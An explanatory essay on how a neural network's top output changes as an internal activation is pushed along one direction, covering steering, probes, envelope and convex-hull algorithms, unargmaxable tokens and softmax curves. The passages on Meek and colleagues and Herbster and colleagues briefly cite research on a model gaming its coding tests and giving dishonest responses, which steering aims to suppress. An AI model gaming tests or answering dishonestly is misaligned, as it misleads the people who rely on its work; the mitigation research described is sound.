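# Decision boundaries of neural network outputs along a single internal direction

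## What does it mean to map a model's output along one internal direction?

A neural network computes its output in many steps, and each intermediate result is a list of numbers that one can treat as a point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Researchers who want to understand or control a network often pick one direction in that space, shift an intermediate result along it, and record the output at each position. This produces a map with one axis, divided into stretches where different outputs score highest. The points where the highest-scoring output changes are decision boundaries.

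For language models, such a map is useful mostly for steering, which means pushing the internal state along a direction associated with, say, honesty, without retraining the model. Choosing how far to push is difficult. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) note in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that too small a push fails to produce the intended behaviour and too large a push ruins the model's performance. A researcher can use a map along the direction to see where the output changes.

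### A network small enough to work by hand

A layer is one step of the computation. It multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training and adds up the products. Given the input (2, 1), a layer with two units might compute 1·2 + 1·1 = 3 in the first unit and 2·2 − 3·1 = 1 in the second. The result, (3, 1), is an activation, written h. Many layers then apply a nonlinear function. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it leaves (3, 1) unchanged.

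A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds one activation per token at every layer. In the transformer, the usual design, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as the sum of the token's embedding (the list of numbers the model looks up for that token) and the outputs of all previous layers. If the embedding is (1, 2) and two layers add (3, −1) and (−1, 0), the stream holds (3, 1). In large models, it can have tens of thousands of numbers instead of two.

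The last step is the readout (called the "unembedding" in language models), a linear map that gives every possible output a raw score, its logit. Each output has its own row of weights. If the two possible outputs are "yes", with the row (1, 1), and "no", with the row (2, −0.5), then at h = (3, 1) their logits are 1·3 + 1·1 = 4 and 2·3 − 0.5·1 = 5.5. Softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, which gives "yes" about 18% and "no" about 82%. Argmax picks the output with the largest logit, here "no". A map of argmax winners shows only the most likely output at each point, so it leaves out the "yes" that a model sampling from these probabilities would still produce about 18% of the time.

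### One threshold between two outputs

A direction v is a list with as many numbers as the activation, scaled to have length 1. The projection of an activation h onto v, written s = v·h, measures how far h lies along the direction. If v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (3, 1), the projection is 0.6·3 + 0.8·1 = 2.6. Adding a multiple of v moves the activation along the direction to h + tv, where t is the steering strength and h is the base point. With t = 5, the activation becomes (6, 5) and its projection becomes 7.6, which is 5 more than before.

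Suppose nothing but the readout follows. Then every logit changes at a constant rate, and the rate is the output's row multiplied into v. For "yes" it is 1.4 per unit of t, for "no" it is 0.8:

- "yes": 4 + 1.4t
- "no": 5.5 + 0.8t

In general, output k has the logit a_k + b_k t. The two lines meet at the decision boundary, t = 2.5, where both logits are 7.5. The winning region of "no" lies below 2.5, and the winning region of "yes" lies above it. The margin, the largest logit minus the second largest, is 1.5 at the base point, falls to zero at the boundary and returns to 1.5 at t = 5.

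Moving along v also raises the logit of "no", so which output wins depends on the difference between the two rates, 0.6 per unit. If the rates were equal, there would be no boundary, however large they were. With many outputs, the same comparison involves more logits, and with nonlinear layers between v and the outputs, the logits no longer follow straight lines.

### Where directions come from

The most common way to compute v is to take a difference of means. A researcher runs the model on texts that show some trait and on texts that lack it, averages the activations in each group, and subtracts the second average from the first. If the averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), the difference is (3, 4), and dividing by its length of 5 gives v = (0.6, 0.8). *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists variants that subtract the activations of a single pair of prompts, and others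 that take many pairs and extract the main axis of variation among their differences.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations. A linear probe with weights (3, 4) gives the same direction, (0.6, 0.8), when scaled to length 1. Probe training and the difference of means can agree on real models too. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, trained probes for honesty and for compassion and found their directions close to the difference of means at every layer. But a probe learns whatever helps it classify. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that if French text happens to be mostly about men, a probe for French could also pick up maleness.

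Two other sources of directions need no averaging. One is a single neuron, which corresponds to the direction (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the projection onto that direction is the neuron's value. The other is the readout, where a direction can be a row or the difference between two rows, such as the row for "queen" minus the row for "king". In the example, "yes" minus "no" is (−1, 1.5), the direction along which the score for "yes" rises fastest relative to the score for "no".

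*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives three reasons why it is plausible that a concept lies along a direction. A unit that matches its input against a template naturally gives a larger number for a better match. The next layer can pick out a feature stored along a direction in one step, since a layer begins with a linear map. And separate directions for separate features should help a network generalise from less data. The paper also describes how a network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions be only nearly perpendicular. A step of t along v then also shifts the projection onto any other unit direction u by t(u·v), so a push along one feature is usually a small push along many others.

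The evidence that models represent features along single directions is mixed, which matters when choosing a direction. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect many positive cases but also counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle. They also describe a study of a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black or white" reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "mine or yours" reached 99% on the same kind of model. The information did lie along a direction, but not the one the researchers had first thought of. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim that a feature is represented linearly is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. This seems right, and it applies equally to a map drawn along the direction.

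### Reading, adding and setting

"Along a direction" covers three different procedures in published work. In *reading*, one leaves the model alone, runs ordinary inputs through it, and plots each input's output against its projection s. In *adding*, one replaces h by h + tv, with the same t for every input. In *setting*, one chooses a value of s and moves the activation until its projection has that value:

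h + (s − v·h)v

Everything perpendicular to v stays as it was.

An early experiment both measured and set the value of a single unit in a network. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network with 4,096 units to continue Amazon product reviews and found one unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Its values at the end of film reviews formed a histogram with two peaks, one for each sentiment. When they fixed the unit at −1 or 1 while the network generated text, it wrote negative or positive reviews respectively, although the negative ones sometimes contained positive sentences.

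More recent work tends to add multiples of the direction to the model's activations. In a typical example, *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), a study of language models in economic games, pairs the projection onto a trait direction with the model's choice, for instance to cooperate or defect, and then adds positive and negative multiples of the same vector. The projection is an average over the tokens of the response, so it partly reflects a choice the model has already put into words.

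Some interventions set the projection only when it meets a condition. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built a direction from the difference between a model's default behaviour and its behaviour in several hundred assigned roles. They measured projections along it through whole conversations, added multiples of it to change how readily the model took on a role, and clamped the projection whenever it left its normal range. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) write such operations as rules for each token's projection, s. Adding an amount t changes s to s + t for every token. A cap lowers s to a chosen limit only where s exceeds it, and a floor raises s to a chosen limit only where s falls below it.

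For one input, adding and setting trace the same line. Only the labels on the axis differ, by a constant: t = s − v·h. With h = (3, 1), setting the projection to 5.1 means adding 2.5, and the boundary is the same point under either label. The difference appears with more than one input, because each has its own starting projection. Call the familiar activation A, and put two others through the same readout:

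| Activation | Starting projection | Boundary in t | Boundary in s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (3, 1) | 2.6 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| B = (4.2, 2.6) | 4.6 | 0.5 | 5.1 |
| C = (6, 3) | 6.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 |

For A and B, the share of inputs on which "yes" wins jumps from 0 to 100% at 5.1 when plotted against s. Plotted against t, it rises from 0 to 50% at 0.5 and reaches 100% at 2.5. With thousands of inputs, the steps against t would blur into a smooth slope, even though the answer for each input still switches abruptly. The boundaries of A and B coincide in s because the two inputs differ only in their position along v. A and C also differ in the perpendicular part, and for that pair the curve against t has a single jump, at 2.5, while the curve against s has two steps. Which axis gives the sharper average therefore depends on how the inputs differ, and a published average is hard to interpret without knowing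 which axis it was plotted against.

Reading compares different inputs, each with its own perpendicular part of the activation, whereas a line map holds that part fixed. The two can therefore give different results. Without intervention, A, B and C all produce "no", so a plot of output against natural projection is flat from 2.6 to 6.0. But setting A's projection to 6.0, C's natural value, changes A's output to "yes". The moved A and the unmodified C have the same projection but differ in the rest of their activations.

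"Leaving the rest alone" also depends on a choice of coordinates. Park and colleagues show that one can stretch and skew the space of final activations, make the opposite change to the readout, and get exactly the same output probabilities, although angles and projections change. The line through h remains a straight line, but the rule that matches points on A's line to points on C's changes. Because setting relies on that rule and adding does not, there is a modest argument for reporting t alongside s.

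### The threshold of a probe

A linear probe has its own threshold, which is easy to confuse with a decision boundary of the model. If the probe with weights (3, 4) has an offset of −20, it assigns an activation to the positive class when 3h₁ + 4h₂ − 20 > 0. Dividing by 5 gives the equivalent condition on the projection, s > 4. B has a projection of 4.6, so the probe puts it in the positive class. The model outputs "no" for the same activation and would continue to do so until s reached 5.1.

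The difference between the probe's threshold and the model's boundary in this example is not an error. The threshold depends on the labelled examples and the fitting method, and it is the same for all inputs. The boundary depends on the weights that come after the activation and on the base point, which is why it lies at 5.1 for A and 8.5 for C. A researcher can compute the threshold without changing any activation, but finding the boundary requires working out or observing what the model outputs from the moved activation. A probe can also separate its classes perfectly along a direction that has no effect on the output.

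Radford and colleagues fitted a threshold to their sentiment unit and classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. So the unit carried nearly all the information about sentiment in the network's state. But we can't tell from this accuracy at what value of the unit the network's generated text changes from negative to positive. They generated text with the unit fixed only at −1 and 1, so we know that the two settings produce different sentiment, but not where between them the boundary lies or whether there is a single one.

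Herbster and colleagues use a probe's threshold in a steering method. They collected a model's honest and dishonest responses to 50 scenarios and trained a probe, with threshold m, to tell the averaged activations apart. During generation, their method leaves a token alone if its projection is above m. If the projection is below m, the token looks dishonest, and the method sets the projection to a separate target based on the average for honest responses. If m were the model's own boundary, moving each token just past it would be enough to change the output, but fitting m this way doesn't guarantee that it matches that boundary.

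Meek and colleagues chose the limits for their caps and floors in yet another way. They plotted the projections of tokens in which the model was gaming its coding tests beside those of its other reasoning, and tried several cut-offs that separated the two groups well. Stricter limits had a stronger effect but disturbed more tokens, so the researchers chose a compromise. That compromise is neither the cut-off that best separates the two groups nor the point where the model's behaviour changes.

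## Where does each output win when only a linear readout follows?

With two outputs, a linear readout gives two straight lines that cross at most once. A language model has tens of thousands of outputs, one for each token in its vocabulary, and so tens of thousands of lines. Even so, each output wins on at most one continuous stretch of the direction, and most outputs usually never win.

### One interval or none

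Adding t·v to the base point gives output k the logit a_k + b_k t. The intercept a_k is the logit at the base point, and the slope b_k is w_k·v, where w_k is output k's row in the readout. Only the intercept depends on the prompt, because w_k and v are the same for every prompt.

Outputs i and j tie where a_i + b_i t = a_j + b_j t, which gives

t = (a_i − a_j) / (b_j − b_i)

If outputs i and j have different slopes, i beats j on a half-line that starts where they are equal and extends to the right if i has the larger slope, or to the left if it has the smaller. If the slopes are equal, the output with the larger intercept is ahead everywhere. To win, i must beat all the other outputs at once, so its winning region is the intersection of the regions where it beats each one, which is either a single interval or empty.

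Take four outputs, unrelated to the activations A, B and C above:

- A = 2 − t
- B = 2.5
- C = 1 + t
- D = 1.5 + 0.5t

Each row of the table gives the values of t at which one output beats each of the others.

| Output | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Beats D | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | t < −0.5 | t < 0.5 | t < 1/3 | t < −0.5 |
| B | t > −0.5 | – | t < 1.5 | t < 2 | −0.5 < t < 1.5 |
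| C | t > 0.5 | t > 1.5 | – | t > 1 | t > 1.5 |
| D | t > 1/3 | t > 2 | t < 1 | – | nowhere |

D beats B only when t is above 2 and beats C only when t is below 1, so its region is empty. It comes closest to winning at t = 1.5, where its logit is 2.25 and those of B and C are both 2.5. A model that samples from its probabilities would produce D about 27% of the time there. D is in second place from t = 1/3 to 1 and beyond t = 2, so the single-interval rule holds only for first place.

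As t increases, the new winner at each boundary has a larger slope than the old one. The winners' slopes therefore rise with t (here −1, 0 and 1), so an output that stops winning never wins again, and K outputs give at most K − 1 boundaries. The output with the smallest slope wins at the far left and the one with the largest slope wins at the far right, whatever their intercepts. Since the slopes don't depend on the prompt, a large enough push in a given direction gives the same winner for every prompt. Between the two ends, the prompt affects which outputs win and where the boundaries fall, but the winners always appear in order of slope.

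### Computing the map

Comparing every pair among 50,000 outputs would take about 1.25 billion comparisons. Machine translation researchers had a much faster way to solve the same kind of problem. In *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation*, Macherey, Och and colleagues (2008) worked with systems that scored each candidate translation by a weighted sum of its features. When the weights move along a line by an amount γ, each candidate's score becomes a + bγ. The system's error count can change only where the highest-scoring candidate changes, so the researchers wanted to find those points exactly.

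Their procedure, for which they credit earlier work by Och on the line search, finds the upper envelope, the highest of the lines at each point:

1. Sort the lines by slope, smallest first. Where several have the same slope, keep the one with the largest intercept.
2. Put the first line on a stack and record −∞ as the start of its region.
3. Take the next line and compute where it crosses the line on top of the stack.
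4. If the crossing lies at or before the start of the top line's region, discard the top line, because the new line overtakes it before it can win. Then compare the new line with whichever line is now on top.
5. Otherwise, put the new line on the stack and record the crossing as its start. Return to step 3 until no lines remain.

In the example, the sorted order is A, B, D, C. A goes on the stack first. B crosses A at −0.5, so B goes on the stack with a start of −0.5. D crosses B at 2, after B's start, so D goes on the stack and, among the first three outputs, wins beyond 2. C crosses D at 1, before D's start, so D comes off the stack. C crosses B at 1.5, after B's start, so C goes on the stack with a start of 1.5. A therefore wins below −0.5, B wins between −0.5 and 1.5, and C wins above 1.5.

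Macherey and colleagues show that the procedure handles each line at most three times after the sort, so its running time is mostly spent sorting and grows as K log K. For 50,000 outputs, sorting takes something like 800,000 comparisons. Computing the intercepts and slopes takes more computation, about 400 million multiplications for an activation with 4,096 numbers. Since the slopes don't depend on the prompt, a researcher can sort once per direction and reuse the order for every prompt.

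One could instead compute the logits at evenly spaced values of t and note the winner at each. This is easier to program, but it can miss a region narrower than the spacing. For example, the winners at t = −1, 2 and 5 are A, C and C, which misses B's region, 2 units wide.

Finding how far one can push before the output changes doesn't require a sort. One can compute where the current winner ties with each steeper line and take the nearest tie. From B at t = 0, the ties are at 1.5 with C and at 2 with D, so the output changes at 1.5. Repeating this step from each new winner traces the rest of the map to the right, and using shallower lines instead traces it to the left. If only a few outputs win, this takes only a few passes through the vocabulary.

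### Lines as points

Plotting each output as a point, with its slope on the horizontal axis and its intercept on the vertical axis, also shows which outputs win. In the example, the points are A = (−1, 2), B = (0, 2.5), C = (1, 1) and D = (0.5, 1.5). A string stretched over the top of the points from the leftmost to the rightmost bends at B and passes above D. This string is the upper convex hull, and an output wins somewhere on the line exactly when its point is a corner of the hull, counting the two ends.

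The test works because a_k + b_k t measures how far the point (b_k, a_k) lies in the direction (t, 1). As t grows from −∞ to ∞, that direction turns from left through straight up to right, and the farthest point moves from corner to corner along the hull. Each boundary is the negative of an edge's slope. The edge from A to B has slope 0.5 and the edge from B to C has slope −1.5, so the boundaries are again −0.5 and 1.5. *Minimum Error Rate Training and the Convex Hull Semiring* (2013) describes this correspondence for the translation problem, but uses a different sign convention that makes the boundaries equal to the edge slopes.

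The picture also shows why D can't win. The midpoint between B and C has the same slope as D, 0.5, but an intercept of 1.75. So the average of B's and C's logits is 1.75 + 0.5t, which is 0.25 above D at every t. The higher of the two logits is at least their average, so it always beats D. D would need an intercept above 1.75 to win anywhere.

### How many outputs win on a line?

All K outputs could win, for instance if their points lay on a downward-opening parabola, where every point is a corner of the hull. But if the points form a cloud, nearly all of them lie inside the hull, so an output needs an unusual slope, an unusually high intercept, or an unusual combination of the two to win anywhere along the direction.

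If every output's slope and intercept are independent draws from Gaussian distributions, the expected number of winners follows from a classical problem in geometry. Rényi and Sulanke (1963), in *Über die konvexe Hülle von n zufällig gewählten Punkten*, asked how many edges the convex hull of random points in the plane has. *On the boundary structure of the convex hull of random points* (2021) recounts their approach, which uses the fact that two points are the ends of an edge if all the others lie on the same side of the line through them. For the upper hull, this means that every other output has a lower logit where the two outputs tie. Multiplying the probability that a pair forms an edge by the number of pairs gives the expected number of edges.

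*Random Convex Hulls and Extreme Value Statistics*, a survey by Majumdar, Comtet and Randon-Furling (2009), reports that the expected number of edges on the convex hull of K Gaussian points approaches 2√(2π ln K) as K grows. By symmetry, half of these edges are expected to be on the top of the hull, so the expected number of boundaries is about √(2π ln K). For K = 50,000, this is about 8.2.

The formula is exact only in the limit, but *On sequences of convex records in the plane* (Godrèche and Luck, 2024) gives correction terms for finite numbers of points. With these, the full hull has about 15 corners at K = 50,000, which means about 7.5 boundaries and 8.5 winners, since there is always one more region than there are boundaries. So "about eight" is right in either case. A vocabulary four times as large would add only about half a winner. For four Gaussian points, the exact mean is 3.65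 corners, or 2.8 winners, so the example in which three of four outputs win is typical.

Under the same assumption, we can calculate where the boundaries fall. If the intercepts have standard deviation σ_a and the slopes have standard deviation σ_b, half of the expected boundaries lie within σ_a/σ_b of the base point. This is because, once both axes have the same scale, the cloud looks the same from every angle, and the direction (t, 1) makes half of its total turn between t = −1 and t = 1. With σ_a = 2 and σ_b = 0.1, the range extends 20 units on each side. On average, an experiment limited to this range would include about four changes of winner and exclude roughly as many farther out.

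The estimate doesn't depend much on the slopes and intercepts being independent. Godrèche and Luck point out that stretching or skewing the plane doesn't change the hull's number of corners, so correlated Gaussian slopes and intercepts give the same expected count as independent ones. The shape of the distribution matters much more. If the points were spread evenly over a disk, Godrèche and Luck's results would give about 125 corners for 50,000 points, and so about 62 boundaries. But Majumdar and colleagues report a theorem by Carnal that for certain circularly symmetric distributions the average number of edges tends to 4, which would leave about three winners.

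Real readouts may not satisfy the Gaussian assumption, for three reasons. Training gives the likely next tokens unusually high intercepts at the base point. If v is the difference between two rows of the readout, those two outputs tend to have extreme slopes. Tokens with related meanings can have similar rows, so their points cluster. I expect these effects to lower the number of winners more often than they raise it, though a readout that arranged many answers along a curve would raise it. The algorithm gives the exact number of winners for any prompt and direction, so the assumption isn't needed when studying a particular model.

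### Losing on one line and losing everywhere

On a typical line, then, all but a handful of 50,000 outputs lose at every t. Another prompt or direction would put different outputs in the lead, so we can conclude little about an output from its losing on one line. More outputs win if one can combine two directions freely, moving in a plane instead of along a line. A formula by Raynaud, which Majumdar and colleagues also report, suggests a few dozen winners among 50,000 Gaussian outputs in that case.

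Some outputs can't win at any activation. Suppose three outputs have the rows (0, 3), (3, −3) and (−3, −3), and a fourth has their average, (0, −1). At every activation the fourth logit is the average of the other three, so it can never be the largest. The argument is the same as for D, but here it applies to the rows themselves, so it holds for every base point and direction.

Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, proved more generally that if a word's row lies inside the convex hull of all the rows, some word on the hull always has a higher probability. They then looked for such interior words in small language models with activations of 50, 100 and 200 dimensions. Exact hull algorithms were too slow above ten dimensions, so they used an approximate detector. In a ten-dimensional test, nearly all the words it flagged were interior, but it found only 68% of the interior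 words.

To test whether the flagged interior words were at a disadvantage, they recorded the highest probability that each word reached on the training text and averaged this over the top 500 words in each group. In one model with 50 dimensions, the average was 0.004% for interior words and 44.3% for the others. With 200 dimensions, the averages were 0.113% and 99.0%. In a second type of model, which mixes several softmaxes, the average for interior words was 40.0% at 200 dimensions. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies to each softmax separately. A word can come second in every softmax, behind a different word each time, and still come first in the mixture.

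The theorem also doesn't cover readouts that add a constant, or bias, to each logit. A large enough bias can make an output win even if its row lies inside the hull. A line map is one such readout, with the single number t as its input, the slopes as its rows and the intercepts as its biases. In the example, B's slope of 0 lies between those of A and C, and B wins only because of its intercept.

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, developed an exact test that includes the bias. For output k to beat output i, the activation x must satisfy

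(w_i − w_k)·x + (β_i − β_k) < 0

where β is the bias. Each such condition confines x to a half-space, the counterpart of the half-line above, and k can win only if all the half-spaces overlap. A linear programme, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, settles the question by looking for the largest ball that fits in the overlap. If no ball fits, the output is "unargmaxable". The researchers also limited each coordinate of x to between −100 and 100, since real activations aren't arbitrarily large.

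Running this linear programme for a whole vocabulary was too slow, so the researchers first tried a faster search. It starts with x equal to the output's own row, where its logit is likely to be high. If another output wins there, the search reflects x across the boundary between the two and tries again, up to 2,500 times. Finding an x where the output wins proves that it can win. The researchers ran the linear programme only when the search failed, because it could have missed such an x.

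Researchers tested 150 models and found unargmaxable tokens in 13, all of them translation models from a single collection of 32. The tokens were mostly single characters and garbled fragments that rarely occur in text, and the researchers didn't expect them to affect translation quality. None of the seven language models, which included GPT-2 and several versions of BERT, had any, and the quick search on these models averaged fewer than 1.2 steps per token. The researchers also found that with 10,000 randomly initialised rows, unargmaxable outputs should not be expected once the activation has more than about 30 dimensions. Trained rows aren't random, but this helps explain why an effect that seemed common in small models is rare in wider ones.

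There is little later evidence, but it agrees with the earlier results. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports running the same code on two more transformer language models and finding no word that couldn't win. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) describes how an outsider could find unargmaxable tokens in a commercial model from its outputs alone, but gives no count. These checks don't establish that the largest current models have no such tokens, though probably few common tokens are affected, given how easily the earlier language models passed.

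Every token can win somewhere even when there are far more tokens than dimensions. In two dimensions, placing all the rows on a circle makes each row a corner of the hull, so every output wins somewhere. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that two dimensions suffice for any vocabulary size. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) contains a more general theorem that representing every possible even split among k outputs takes at least 2k dimensions. A single winner is the case k = 1. But training may not find such an arrangement. Godey and Artzi trained a transformer with 576 dimensions on sequences that repeat a single symbol, and with a vocabulary of 131,072 symbols it failed to learn the pattern properly at any learning rate they tried.

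### What final normalisation changes

Most language models don't pass the last activation straight to the readout. They first normalise it, which means dividing it by a measure of its overall size, and then multiply each coordinate by a learned constant. Some versions also subtract the average of the coordinates. The subtraction and the learned constants are linear, so one can absorb them into the readout's rows. The division is not linear, because the size of h + tv changes with t. If r(t) is that size, output k has the logit

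(a_k + b_k t) / r(t)

The logits now follow curves, but the boundaries don't move. At any given t, the model divides every logit by the same positive number, so the largest logit stays the largest. The upper-envelope algorithm therefore works unchanged on the undivided lines. Sampling temperature doesn't move the boundaries either, because it also divides every logit by one positive number.

A bias added after the division does move the boundaries. GPT-2, for example, adds a learned vector after its final normalisation, and the readout turns this into a constant c_k for each token. Llama models only rescale and have no such constant. With it, the tie between i and j becomes

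(a_i − a_j) + (b_i − b_j)t = (c_j − c_i) r(t)

The squared length of h + tv is |h|² + 2t(v·h) + t², so r(t)² is quadratic in t. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation with up to two solutions. Squaring can introduce false solutions, so one has to check each in the original equation.

If two outputs tie at two points, one of them can win in two separate regions. Let h = (3, 0) and v = (0, 1), and let the normalisation divide by the length of the activation, √(9 + t²). Output Q has the row (1, 0) and no bias, so its logit is 3/√(9 + t²). Output P has the row (0, 0) and a bias of 0.6, so its logit is always 0.6. At the base point, t = 0, Q wins with a logit of 1. As t moves away from zero in either direction, the activation grows longer and Q's logit shrinks, until the two outputs tie at t = ±4. Q wins between these points, and P wins beyond them on both sides. Without the bias, P's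 logit would be 0 and Q would win everywhere.

Winners also no longer have to appear in order of slope, so the stack algorithm, which relies on that order, no longer works. One can still move from boundary to boundary by solving the quadratic for the current winner against every other output and taking the nearest valid solution. Each pair ties at most twice, so K outputs produce at most 2K − 1 regions. If a model without the bias shows an output winning on two separate stretches after a push at the last layer, there is an error in the code or the arithmetic, because nothing after that layer could split the output's region.

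## How do output probabilities change along the direction?

Output probabilities change smoothly along the direction, even at a decision boundary, where the most probable output changes abruptly. A model that samples its outputs draws them according to these probabilities. Most published steering curves plot a probability against steering strength, and they can rise and fall at points unrelated to the boundaries.

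### The softmax law

If output k has the logit a_k + b_k t, softmax gives it the probability

p_k = exp(a_k + b_k t) / Z

where Z is the sum of the same exponential over all outputs. Taking logarithms gives log p_k = a_k + b_k t − log Z. The derivative of log Z is the sum of every output's slope times its probability. This is the mean slope, m, weighted by the current probabilities. Therefore

dp_k/dt = p_k (b_k − m)

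An output gains probability while its slope is above the mean and loses probability while its slope is below it.

The mean slope m also changes, because the probabilities that weight it change. Its derivative is the sum of p_k (b_k − m)², which is the variance of the slopes. This variance is positive unless all the slopes are equal, so the mean rises along the whole line, from the smallest slope at the far left to the largest at the far right. It passes each intermediate slope exactly once, so the probability of an output with an intermediate slope has a single peak. The probability of the output with the largest slope rises throughout, and that of the output with the smallest slope falls throughout.

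With only two outputs, the law gives a logistic curve. In the earlier example, "yes" has the logit 4 + 1.4t and "no" has 5.5 + 0.8t, so the probability of "yes" is 1 / (1 + exp(1.5 − 0.6t)). It is 18% at the base point, 50% at the boundary of t = 2.5 and 82% at t = 5. The rise from 10% to 90% takes about 7.3 units of t, although the more probable output changes at a single point. With more outputs, an individual probability need not be logistic, but the log-odds of any pair, log(p_i/p_j), are still linear in t, with slope b_i − b_j.

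### A peak is not a winning region

In the example with four outputs, A = 2 − t, B = 2.5, C = 1 + t and D = 1.5 + 0.5t, and D never wins. The softmax law gives these probabilities:

| t | A | B | C | D | Mean slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 79.4% | 17.7% | 0.5% | 2.4% | −0.78 |
| 0 | 27.6% | 45.5% | 10.2% | 16.7% | −0.09 |
| 0.22 | 22.3% | 46.0% | 12.8% | 18.9% | 0.00 |
| 1.5 | 4.6% | 34.3% | 34.3% | 26.7% | 0.43 |
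| 1.77 | 3.1% | 30.3% | 39.6% | 27.0% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 6.3% | 76.6% | 17.1% | 0.85 |

D's probability peaks where the mean slope equals D's own slope of 0.5. With x = exp(t), this condition becomes x² − 4.48x − 8.15 = 0, which gives x ≈ 5.87 and t ≈ 1.77. D's probability there is 27%, more than ten times its value at t = −2, but C still leads by almost 13 percentage points. Someone who plotted only D's curve would see a clear rise and fall and might wrongly conclude that D is the model's answer near the peak.

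An output that wins somewhere can also peak outside the region where it wins. Raising D's intercept from 1.5 to 1.76 makes D win between t = 1.48 and t = 1.52, but its probability still peaks at t = 1.77, where C wins. An output's own intercept affects where it wins but never where it peaks. At the peak, the output's slope equals the mean slope, so giving that slope more weight leaves the mean unchanged.

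Changing the sampling temperature also changes the probabilities without moving any of the boundaries. Halving the temperature doubles every logit, which shifts the peak in D's probability from 1.77 to 1.53 and lowers it to 23%.

### Slopes that come from training data

Taimeskhanov and colleagues use the same law to predict how steering affects a language model. This requires the slopes, which they derive from the training data of a simplified model.

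In their setting, the vocabulary divides into equally large groups of tokens, called concepts, and each context contains tokens from only one group. A token has one probability after contexts from its own group and a lower one after all other contexts. The network has a freely adjustable activation for each context and a linear readout, with nothing in between, and it has learned the training probabilities perfectly. Perfect learning is realistic for such a small problem, since one model the researchers trained reached a loss of 1.3318, against a theoretical minimum of about 1.3317. The assumptions about language are much less realistic. The researchers acknowledge that real contexts can mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely match a fixed set of tokens.

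The steering vector is the difference of means between contexts from the target group and other contexts. Since the readout is linear, a token's slope is its average logit after target contexts minus its average logit after the others. In a perfectly trained model, each logit is a log probability plus a constant that softmax cancels, so the slope is also the difference between the token's average log probabilities in the two sets. The slope is therefore positive for every token in the target group and zero or negative for every other token.

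Suppose a vocabulary has three lowercase letters (x, y, z), three uppercase letters (X, Y, Z) and three Greek letters, and the steering vector runs from uppercase contexts to lowercase ones. The last column gives the steering strength at which each token's probability peaks when the model starts from an uppercase context. As in the paper, a strength of 1 means adding the full difference of means, not a unit vector.

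| Token | After uppercase | After lowercase | Slope | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 2% | −3.22 | none, falls throughout |
| Y | 30% | 2% | −2.71 | −0.13 |
| Z | 10% | 1% | −2.30 | 0.09 |
| Greek letters, together | 5% | 5% | 0 | 0.50 |
| z | 1% | 10% | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| y | 2% | 30% | 2.71 | 1.13 |
| x | 2% | 50% | 3.22 | none, rises throughout |

At a strength of 1, the model's probabilities are exactly those it would have after a lowercase context. Strengths above 1 exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of context. The letters y and z then lose probability again, even though they belong to the target, until only x remains.

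By the paper's single-peak theorem, this pattern holds for any vocabulary that meets the assumptions. Each token's probability peaks once, except for the tokens with the largest or smallest slope, and every off-target token peaks before any target token. Off-target tokens peak first because the mean slope has to pass zero before it can become positive. Taimeskhanov and colleagues infer a useful range of strengths in which the target tokens have gained probability but the probability isn't yet concentrated on a few of them. The peaks depend on the context, so the best strength should differ from prompt to prompt.

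### Whole concepts and overall performance

Researchers who steer a model usually care more about a concept, such as joy, than about any one token. Summing the law over a group of tokens with total probability P shows that the group's log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), change at a rate equal to the mean slope inside the group minus the mean slope outside it. For the target concept, this difference is always positive, so the concept keeps gaining probability even after the probabilities of most of its tokens have peaked.

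Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the resulting curve as a tanh, which is a logistic curve rescaled to run from −1 to 1. This form alone puts little constraint on the curve's shape, because the argument of the tanh is itself a function of the strength, and any probability strictly between 0 and 1 can be written this way. The theorem establishes that the argument rises throughout for the target concept and changes no faster than the range of the slopes allows. A curve with a plateau in the middle would also meet both conditions, for instance if a target token and an off-target token with nearly equal slopes shared most of the probability over some range of strengths.

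Other concepts can behave in different ways. If all of a concept's slopes lie below those of every other token, its probability falls throughout. If a concept contains neither the largest nor the smallest slope, its probability goes to zero in both directions. (The paper's commentary describes this second case as a return to the unsteered value, but the formula in the theorem gives zero.)

The theory also predicts the cost of steering, which the researchers measure by cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next. The derivative of cross-entropy is the mean slope under steering minus the mean slope without it, averaged over contexts. At zero strength the two are equal, so the curve is flat there. Its second derivative is the average variance of the slopes, which gives a U-shape near zero:

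increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½ × (average variance of the slopes) × (strength)²

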